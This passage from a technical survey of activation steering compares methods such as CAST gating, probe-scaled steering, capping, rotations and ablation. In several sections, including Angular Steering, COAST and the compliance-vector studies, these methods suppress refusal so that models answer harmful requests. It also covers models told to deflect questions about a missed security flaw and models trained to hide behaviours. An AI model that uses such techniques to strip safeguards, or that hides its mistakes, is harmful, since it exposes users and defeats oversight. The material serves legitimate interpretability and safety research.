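5. If the similarity is on the harmful side of the threshold, add αv while the model writes its answer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

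The similarity in step 4 is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, with the gate opening below it. Suppose c has length 1 and a prompt's activation has length 10. If their dot product is 0.3, the similarity is 0.03, so the gate opens and the model receives the refusal vector. If the dot product is 0.7, the similarity is 0.07 and the gate stays closed. This example omits a tanh function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection. Low similarity can indicate a harmful prompt because PCA finds only a line along which the prompts differ, and the search then determines which values go with harmful prompts.

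The table shows the percentage of prompts that the models refused, out of 450 harmful and 500 harmless ones. "Always" means adding the refusal vector to every prompt.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
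| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Average of all seven models | 43.8 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 1.8 | 85.4 | 3.6 |

CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and avoided nearly all of the refusals of harmless ones. Developers can also make a model refuse prompts that match any of several conditions, or reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything except, for example, health questions. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when the subject was very different from the others, so hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions.

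### When the gate is wrong

The refusal rates give a rough estimate of how often the gate made mistakes. In Hermes 2 Pro, always steering raised harmless refusals by 90.8 points and CAST raised them by 1.4, so the gate probably opened on about 1.5% of harmless prompts. By the same calculation, it probably opened on 81% of harmful prompts. For Zephyr Beta, the estimates are 7% of harmless prompts and 83% of harmful ones. These estimates assume that the refusal vector would work equally well on prompts that opened the gate and prompts that didn't.

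Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. At the rates estimated for Hermes 2 Pro, the gate would open on 81 of these and on about 1,500 harmless requests, so about 95% of its interventions would be mistakes. Using several gates increases false alarms. If each of five gates opens wrongly on 2% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, at least one will open wrongly on 9.6% of them.

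The test was also easy. Lee and colleagues generated the harmful training prompts by varying questions from the same benchmark that supplied the harmful test prompts. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from a single collection of instructions, so a gate could do well by telling the two sources apart.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, which resemble neither collection, and reports 0% accuracy for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The paper proposes a competing method, and more careful tuning of CAST might have prevented this failure. CAST is sensitive to its settings, with useful thresholds between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr's harmfulness condition. The result still shows that a gate can fail because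 a threshold that separates two kinds of text may put a third kind on either side. The second premise, that the data recover the intended direction and not a correlate, applies to the condition vector as much as to the steering vector.

### Setting the strength with a probe

CAST either adds the whole vector or does nothing, but a probe can set intermediate strengths. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), which Tianlong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the strength for each input to reduce several kinds of hallucination. MERA, a 2025 method by Hedström and colleagues, sets the strength by an activation's distance from the boundary where a linear probe's prediction changes. An activation 2 units on the wrong side gets twice the correction of an activation 1 unit past the boundary.

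Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, point out that MERA protects text from steering if it resembles the target behaviour, when the text that needs protection is often something else. If the target is a few refusal phrases, for example, every ordinary answer needs protection.

Their own method, DSAS, therefore uses three sets of examples: the behaviour to remove, the behaviour to produce instead, and neutral text that should stay the same. At each layer, a logistic-regression probe learns to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. The probe's output p(h), a probability between 0 and 1, multiplies the change that any steering method would make. With a constant vector, this gives

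h′ = h + p(h)αv

At a strength of 4, a token that the probe gives a probability of 0.95 receives 3.8v, and one that it gives a probability of 0.03 receives 0.12v. If steering at earlier layers has already moved a token away from the unwanted text, the probe gives it a lower probability, so it receives less steering at later layers.

A gradual gate reduces the effect of small errors, but it also steers when the probe's output is ambiguous. An uninformative probe gives probabilities near 0.5, which means half-strength steering on everything, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers whose probes are inaccurate. They train the probes on averages over whole texts because individual tokens have no toxicity labels, but the probes are then applied to single tokens, which may look quite different from an average. According to the paper, DSAS reduced toxicity more than CAST,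 MERA and AlphaSteer did and preserved more of the model's performance.

The strength of steering can also depend on the activation itself. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, choose at most 100 entries of the activation and multiply each by a factor. With a factor of 1.5, an entry of 2 becomes 3 and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.3. The size of the change therefore depends on the input, but the method doesn't detect whether the input needs steering.

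### Moving each token only up to a target

A probability says how confident a probe is, but not how far an activation should move. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, specify where it should end up. They train a probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, rescale its weights to a direction v̂ of length 1, and measure each token's projection ρ = h·v̂. If ρ is at or above the probe's boundary m, they leave the token alone. Otherwise they use one of two rules:

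- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the projection to a fixed target s, based on the average for honest answers: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves the projection to the opposite side of the boundary. At full strength, h′ = h + 2(m − ρ)v̂.

Activation capping follows a similar rule but stops at the boundary. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, raise any projection below a minimum τ to exactly τ:

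h′ = h − v̂ min(h·v̂ − τ, 0)

The table compares these rules with a constant vector for three tokens. The boundary and the cap are both 1, and the target is 3.

| Projection before | Adding 3v̂ | StTP | StMP | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The constant vector pushes the last token furthest from where it should be, because that token needed no steering. StTP has a jump at the boundary, where a token at 0.99 moves to 3 and a token at 1.01 stays put. StMP and capping have no such jump, so a small error in the boundary matters less. However, StMP reverses the order of the tokens it moves, so those that began furthest on the dishonest side end furthest on the honest side.

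Herbster and colleagues tested the two rules on Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, the system prompt states that the model missed a security flaw during a code review and tells it to deflect questions about the mistake. The affected user then asks what happened. Constant steering, StTP and StMP all made Llama's answers considerably more honest, with peak scores between about 62 and 77 out of 100. Their side effects differed more. Constant steering harmed general ability the most and StMP the least, while StTP reduced it only when steering Llama towards honesty.

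Constant steering also made the models repeat themselves much more in conversations of five or ten turns. This fits the earlier finding that repeated pushes can accumulate. StTP and StMP caused less repetition, probably because they don't push tokens that are already above the boundary. The honesty direction also worked on problems that no system prompt had caused. In AuditBench, whose models were trained to hide certain behaviours, steering doubled the rate at which the hidden behaviours were discovered.

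### Keeping a model in character

Lu and colleagues developed capping to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual role as helpful assistants. They had three models answer questions in the voices of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation when it answers as the characters. Coding questions and practical requests kept the models near the assistant end of this axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

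The researchers set the cap at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of answers. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. On 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not reduce total performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and it raised some scores slightly. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the cap, so results on new prompts may be worse.

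In one simulated conversation, a distressed user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind. The unsteered model encouraged them, while the capped model treated the messages as signs of serious distress. Such examples illustrate how capping can work but don't show how often it would.

Distance from the assistant persona is only a rough indicator of harm. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers on the next turn ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping therefore restrains harmless role-play as well. The cap is also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers, so it probably makes small changes to many answers that don't need changing.

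*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If ordinary answers in another language have projections below the English cap, capping will change them unnecessarily.

### How vectors interfere

Developers often want more than one change, such as answers that are both cautious and brief. The simplest approach is to add a vector for each behaviour:

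h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

If both vectors have length 1 and are added with strength 1, the activation moves along each vector by 1 plus the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives examples in two dimensions.

| Vectors | Cosine | Sum | Shift along the first | Shift along the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.45 | (0.55, 0.89) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
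| (1, 0) and (0.46, 0.89) | 0.46 | (1.46, 0.89) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| (2.8, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (2.8, 1) | 2.8 | 1 |

In the second row the vectors partly cancel. In the third they reinforce each other, so each behaviour is steered more strongly than the developer chose. In the last row the sum points mostly along the longer vector, with a cosine of 0.94 to it but only 0.34 to the shorter one.

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between steering vectors and the ratio of their lengths in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert answers, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic answers. Among vectors for personality traits, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest at the same layer.

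Rescaling the vectors to equal length solves the last problem. Higher strengths can make up for cancellation, but they also disturb the model's other computations more. To move the activation by 1 along both vectors in the second row, each strength has to rise to 1.82. The sum then has a length of 1.91, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors that produce the same shift.

### When simple addition works

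Early attempts to steer several behaviours at once had mixed results. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, report that Teun van der Weij and colleagues had little success in 2024 when they summed vectors for several safety-related concepts and added the total at one layer. In 2025 Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues added two vectors at different layers and got a model to follow two writing instructions at once, but they tested this on only one model and a small set of prompts.

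Kang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. They computed vectors for answering in another language, complying with harmful requests and being concise, and tuned each separately in four Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language vector worked best at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. They then applied the vectors together at those settings and compared the results with those from prompting for the same changes. Scores combined success on each target with the relevance of the answer.

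Steering with the language and compliance vectors together scored higher than prompting in all four models. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Using all three vectors scored higher than prompting in every model, but the results again varied widely between languages.

The comparison with prompting favours steering whenever compliance is one of the targets, because safety training makes models resist a written instruction not to refuse. The prompted models often refused. Language and conciseness make a fairer test, because models aren't trained to resist either instruction, and on these prompting did better than adding vectors. The study therefore shows that vectors can work together when each has suitable settings, but not that adding them is a reliable substitute for prompting.

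It also leaves open why the combinations worked. Adding the vectors at separate layers can't be the whole explanation, because the compliance and conciseness vectors shared a layer in the three-way test. Kang and colleagues suggest the combinations worked because the vectors were nearly perpendicular. They attribute the weaker results for language and conciseness to a slight overlap between those two vectors in late layers. But they added both vectors at earlier layers, so that overlap may have little to do with the weaker results.

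### One rotation for several traits

The tones that Ghasemi and colleagues studied are further from perpendicular, and their method, ORBIT, avoids summing fixed vectors. It first builds one subspace containing all the trait directions. At each token, it combines the directions of the traits that the activation points away from, giving more weight to those the activation opposes more strongly. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the combined direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with two perpendicular trait directions, an activation at (−3, −1) would move to (3, 1), which has the same length. ORBIT can then add a small vector to boost traits that are still weak.

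The next table shows a judge's scores for Llama 3.2 3B, on a scale from 0 to 10. The targets were combinations of five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

| Traits steered at once | Unsteered | Adding CAA vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

The gain from adding vectors fell from 1.26 points with one trait to 0.41 with three. ORBIT's gain fell from 2.56 to 1.83, so it kept a much larger share of its effect. But ORBIT was already far ahead with a single trait, when no other vector could interfere. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something other than avoiding interference, perhaps from steering at every layer, which Ghasemi and colleagues say constant vectors can't do without damaging the text. For three conversational tones at once, simple addition scored slightly higher than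 ORBIT in two of the three models.

ORBIT's average scores also hide many failures. When it steered two of the personality traits in this model, only 57% of the targeted traits improved in a typical answer. The gate may be part of the cause, because it treats a projection of zero as the boundary between having a trait and lacking it. Activations aren't centred on zero, so for some traits the gate could be open, or closed, on nearly every token. Herbster and colleagues instead set the boundary using labelled examples, and ORBIT could do the same for each trait.

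## Rotations, projections and distribution matching instead of addition

ORBIT rotates activations, and several other methods also replace addition with a different edit. One motive is that addition changes both an activation's length and its angle to the steering direction at once.

Suppose an activation is h = (3, 4) and the first number represents the behaviour. Its length is 5, and it makes an angle of 53 degrees with the behaviour's direction, (1, 0). In the training examples, activations average (2, 3) without the behaviour and (6, 3) with it, so the mean difference is (4, 0). Adding this vector to h gives (7, 4), which reduces the angle to 30 degrees but increases the length to 8.1. The same vector would turn a longer activation less if it started at the same angle.

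The table compares addition with removal of the direction, an affine edit, a rotation and a transport map.

| Edit | Result | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 53° |
| Addition | (7, 4) | 8.1 | 30° |
| Removal | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 90° |
| Affine edit, strength 0 | (2, 4) | 4.5 | 63° |
| Affine edit, strength 1 | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 34° |
| Rotation to addition's angle | (4.3, 2.5) | 5.0 | 30° |
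| Transport | (6.5, 3.5) | 7.4 | 28° |

### Removing a direction or setting its level

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. In the example, h·v̂ is 3, so the first number becomes 0. Ablation has no strength setting to tune, and it makes the projection onto v̂ 0 on every input. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used ablation to stop chat models from refusing. Adding the mean difference after ablation made them refuse again.

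Zero is a questionable target, for the same reason that mean-centring is needed. In the example, activations without the behaviour average 2 along the direction, so ablation moves them past their normal level. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, therefore proposed affine concept editing (ACE), which first sets the projection to a reference level:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂ + (μ₋·v̂)v̂ + αr

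Here μ₋ is the average activation without the behaviour, and r is the mean difference. The first number becomes 2 at α = 0 and 6 at α = 1, whatever it was before. In ACE, α therefore sets the final level of the behaviour. Clamping does the same for an SAE feature, as does Steer-to-Target-Projection for tokens on the wrong side of its boundary.

Marshall and colleagues tested refusal in ten models, editing every token at one layer near the middle. With ACE, Llama 3 8B answered both a harmful and a harmless request at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Ordinary addition changes nothing at α = 0, so the model still refused the harmful request. However, ACE's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests nearly coincided only when α was about −0.5 or 1.5. Since ACE gives every token the same projection onto v̂, the remaining difference must come from other parts of the activation.

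The reference level mattered most in a model based on RWKV, a recurrent network that has no ordinary attention heads. Ablation made it produce nonsense, while ACE at α = 0 produced coherent text. More thorough methods of erasing the concept didn't improve control in preliminary tests and often made it worse. Setting the same level everywhere also overrides how the model would classify each request, so Marshall and colleagues suggest that addition may be better when a developer only wants to bias the model towards a behaviour.

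### Rotating within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. They compute a mean difference at two points in each layer and choose the one most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which these mean differences vary between layers, after removing any overlap with b₁. Both axes have length 1. If h_P is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, turning it to the angle θ gives

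h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12) and the plane is spanned by the first two coordinate axes. Rotating to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 12), which has the same length, 13. The cosine with b₁ rises from 0.23 to 0.38, the maximum for this plane because the third coordinate stays at 12. Using a fixed plane leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which also limits how far the method can steer.

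Vu and Nguyen describe addition and ablation as special cases of rotation, since after normalisation both amount to rotating the activation. But both operations rotate it in the plane that contains the activation and the steering vector, and that plane differs between inputs. Angular Steering uses the same plane for all inputs, so it does not exactly reproduce either operation.

The researchers rotated the input to every attention block and MLP in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trying angles 10 degrees apart. The models mostly refused harmful requests over one range of angles and answered them over the opposite range, with evasive or partial answers in between. Rotating in a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Rotating every activation made the two smallest models incoherent at many angles, and one of them sometimes replied to English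 requests with refusals in Chinese. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that point towards refusal, kept the text more coherent.

### A disputed correction

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, January 2026) claimed that the formula above doesn't preserve the activation's length, and blamed this for incoherent text in small models. The claim is wrong if the axes are perpendicular and have length 1. The formula then replaces h_P with a vector of the same length in the same plane and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the total length can't change. The paper proves only that the activation changes at θ = 0, and infers from this that its length changes too. A program could still change the length if a bug gave it axes that aren't perpendicular or don't have length 1.

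Their replacement turns every activation by the angle θ, whereas the original formula turns it to θ. When θ is 200 degrees, an activation at 60 degrees ends at 260 degrees under the replacement and at 200 degrees under the original. They compared the two formulas at the angle that worked best for the replacement. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the steered models answered, as judged by a classifier. "Selected layers" are those where the average projections for harmful and harmless requests have opposite signs.

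| Model | Turn to θ, selected layers | Turn by θ, selected layers | Turn by θ, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.9 | 74.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0 | 84.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.9 | 68.3 | 27.9 |

Dang and Ngo attribute the difference between the first two columns to length. A simpler explanation is that θ meant different things in the two formulas. With the original formula, the models still refused 97–98% of the requests, as expected if the angle was a poor choice for suppressing refusal. Searching for the best angle separately for each formula would show which explanation is right. The last two columns are better evidence that choosing layers helps, although the angle suited the selected layers there too.

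The paper also reports better results than addition, but its control scores for addition and for standard Angular Steering are identical to four decimal places in all eight models, which would be very unlikely for two separately tuned methods. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how addition would perform with a well-tuned vector.

### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (June 2026), Aparin and Gaintseva varied the angle and length of activations separately. They compared six edits that used the same mean-difference vector in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. The target behaviours were truthfulness, positive sentiment (on two datasets) and non-toxic text.

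| Edit | Same final angle for every token | Keeps length |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at a fixed strength | No | No |
| The same, rescaled to the old length | No | Yes |
| Addition matched to each token | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target angle | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target angle, then scaling | Yes | No |

They first trained probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. The first two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, and the third did little better than guessing. Information about these behaviours was therefore almost entirely in the direction of the activation.

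The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. Matched addition and rotation to a target angle give each activation the same direction, so their results differ only in length. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity much more than matched addition did, and it often lowered MMLU accuracy more. Matched addition doesn't change an activation's component perpendicular to the steering vector, so an activation that starts out perpendicular to the vector grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), where γ is the target cosine. This factor is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5 and 1.40 for 0.7.

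In a more direct test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the target cosine at 0.7 and made the rotated activations 20% longer. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. The best length was the longest they tried, so an even longer one might have worked better.

They suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for other information. But the next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same mixture of behaviour and other information at either length. Another possible explanation is that later layers can turn a short activation more easily. For example, adding a layer's output of length 1, perpendicular to the activation, turns an activation of length 5 by 11 degrees but one of length 8.1 by only 7 degrees.

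Neither explanation accounts well for why rescaling activations to their original length after ordinary addition made little difference, even though this also changed only their length. Preserving length also didn't guarantee good text. At high strengths, rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition did, though both preserve length.

### Mapping one distribution onto another

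A mean difference describes how the average activation changes with the behaviour, but the spread can change as well. Linear-AcT, which Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2024, maps the distribution of activations without the behaviour onto the distribution with it, one dimension at a time. Written with a mean and a spread for each dimension i, the map is

hᵢ′ = μᵢ⁺ + (σᵢ⁺/σᵢ⁻)(hᵢ − μᵢ⁻)

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and the signs + and − mark examples with and without the behaviour. If both distributions are normal, no other map between them moves values by a smaller average squared distance. Such a map is an optimal transport map.

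In the example, let the standard deviations be (1, 2) without the behaviour and (0.5, 1) with it. The first number becomes 6 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 6.5, and the second becomes 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 3.5. The second number changes even though its mean is the same in both sets. If the standard deviations were the same in both sets, the map would only add the difference in means. Treating each dimension separately takes little computation, but it can't correct a change in how two dimensions vary together.

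*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible kind of transport. Its method, COBRAS, looks for the way to move one set of activations to the other that stays closest to random drift, and uses the solution to weight the training examples. It steers each activation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, so the direction depends on where the activation starts. It steers less when the activation already resembles the desired examples, and less or not at all when the prompt is unlike the training data. After steering, it restores the activation's original length.

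COBRAS treats activations as points on a sphere, which is reasonable only if their lengths are similar. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the length at the last token was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths varied much more in Gemma.

Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS beat earlier methods in nearly all their tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification, while mostly preserving ability on other tasks. These results don't show that a variable direction caused the improvement, because COBRAS also changes how strongly to steer and whether to steer at all.

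### The edit with the least disturbance

A target angle and a fixed length still leave a choice in spaces with more than two dimensions. In three dimensions, the possible results form a circle around the steering vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published in May, choose the point that is expected to disturb other features least. With x for the new activation and f for the direction of another feature, they define the disturbance as

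E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where E is the average over features and Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of features, so they estimate Σ by averaging hhᵀ over activations from general text. Directions along which activations usually have large projections therefore cost more to disturb.

Suppose the activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the steering vector is (1, 0, 0) and the target cosine is 0.6. The ordinary rotation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a change in the second number causes nine times as much disturbance as an equal change in the third, a better result is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). Excluding the change along the steering vector, which is the same in both cases, the disturbance falls from 0.155 to 0.065. When equal changes in every direction cause equal disturbance, the ordinary rotation is the best choice. Otherwise the method, COAST, starts from that rotation and improves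 it by gradient descent, which slows text generation by 1–4%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by using it to suppress refusal. At the same rate of harmful answers, it preserved up to 20 points more accuracy on general benchmarks than addition did. The next table compares COAST with ordinary rotation, with results averaged over steering strengths.

| Model | Harmful answers, rotation (%) | Harmful answers, COAST (%) | Accuracy, rotation (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) |
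|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

These near ties suggest that most of the advantage over addition came from rotating, and little from minimising disturbance. This may be partly because the measure of disturbance reflects how large activations usually are along a direction, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction along which activations are usually small. In Qwen, disturbance had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, but the comparison included many steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase almost any measure of distance while lowering accuracy.

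### Are behaviours still directions?

None of these methods has consistently beaten adding a well-tuned vector in like-for-like tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that rotation preserved more of the model's ability than addition did. Aparin and Gaintseva found that matched addition, which unlike ordinary addition adjusts its strength to every token, was steadier than rotation at high strengths. The two studies also used different behaviours and measures of damage. ACE has a clearer advantage when the developer wants the same level of refusal on every input.

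The successes of rotation and affine edits are compatible with the first premise, that a behaviour corresponds to a direction. Ablation, ACE, Angular Steering and COAST all start from a mean difference and differ mainly in how they move activations relative to it. The probe results also support the premise for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness. The successes of these edits suggest that addition is a crude way to move along a direction, because the same strength turns some activations much more than others.

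Some evidence suggests that a single direction can be incomplete. ACE set the refusal direction to the same level in harmful and harmless requests, but a difference between them remained. Dang and Ngo found two separate ranges of angles at which Gemma models answered harmful requests, so these models may have more than one direction related to refusal. Comparing COBRAS with a constant direction that used the same rules for strength and for deciding when to steer could provide a stronger test. If COBRAS still performed much better, that would suggest that the best direction varies between activations.

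## Steering chain-of-thought reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, when given a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, DeepSeek-R1 restated the question, considered a city without residential buildings, wrote "Wait", considered something that displays cities, and eventually arrived at the answer, a map.

Steering a chain of thought usually targets a kind of step, such as abandoning an approach, that occurs at only a few places. The model generates each step from all the text before it, so adding or removing one step changes the input to every later step. A developer therefore has to choose when to steer, and to measure both how often the step occurs and whether the final answer is right. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* points out that a chain of thought can also go wrong and recover several times,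 whereas researchers usually judge a short reply once, when it is complete.

### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues studied distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. They collected chains of thought on 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic and probability, and had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example or recalling knowledge. On a sample of 100 tasks, distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences and ordinary models 14.4. The distilled models also used a larger share of their sentences to backtrack and express uncertainty.

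The vector for a behaviour is the average activation over passages with that label, minus the average over all the text. Each labelled passage includes the token just before it, where the model is about to begin the step. The researchers rescaled the vectors to the length of the average activation. For each behaviour, they chose the layer where the vector had the largest estimated effect on the next token, excluding early layers where the vectors resembled particular words. The backtracking vector came from layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 17 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

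On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made those behaviours more frequent in all three models, and subtracting the vectors made them less frequent. GPT-4o labelled the sentences used to build the vectors and to measure their effects, and it sometimes mislabelled them. The study did not measure whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking direction. They ran the same chains of thought through the distilled Llama model and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and computed a steering vector from each model's activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Steering with either vector made the distilled model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. This suggests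 that further training attached a new behaviour to a representation the base model already had.

The most effective vectors came from positions 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, and the base model's vector didn't directly favour words such as "Wait". This suggests that the vector represents something that leads to backtracking, not just its usual opening word. It can't be the only cause, because the vector's direction was also active in much text without backtracking. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though the vector had a much larger effect.

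### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues followed up with *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), where they tested whether steering could make a base model solve problems as well as a reasoning model built from it. Their method runs both models together.

1. Train a small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning step.
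2. Run the reasoning model's text through the base model and find the tokens where their predictions differ. Train one vector per category to make the base model predict what the reasoning model wrote. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
3. To solve a new problem, run both models on the text so far. Where they agree on the next token, use it. Where they disagree, steer the base model with the vector for the most active category and let it choose the token.

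The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards for their own answers.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
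| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four ORZ models and 8% for the four distilled ones. (The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average only if QwQ-32B is included, and that model's training combined imitation and reinforcement learning.) For the ORZ pairs, the method steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested. Steering with random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

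Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, while training it to imitate another model (distillation) teaches it new steps. Ward and colleagues' result fits the claim about distillation, since steering couldn't make the base Llama model backtrack as its distilled version does.

There are two reasons to doubt the first half. The reasoning model still runs at every token and determines where to steer, so the steered base model doesn't reason unaided. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's words, so the vectors could have created some of the behaviour. But there were at most 15 vectors, too few to have stored the answers.

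The size of the gap is another possible explanation, because the smaller ORZ models improved much less on their base models than the distilled ones did. But it can't explain the results at 32 billion parameters, where steering closed 21 points of a 35-point gap in one case and 5 points of a 37-point gap in the other.

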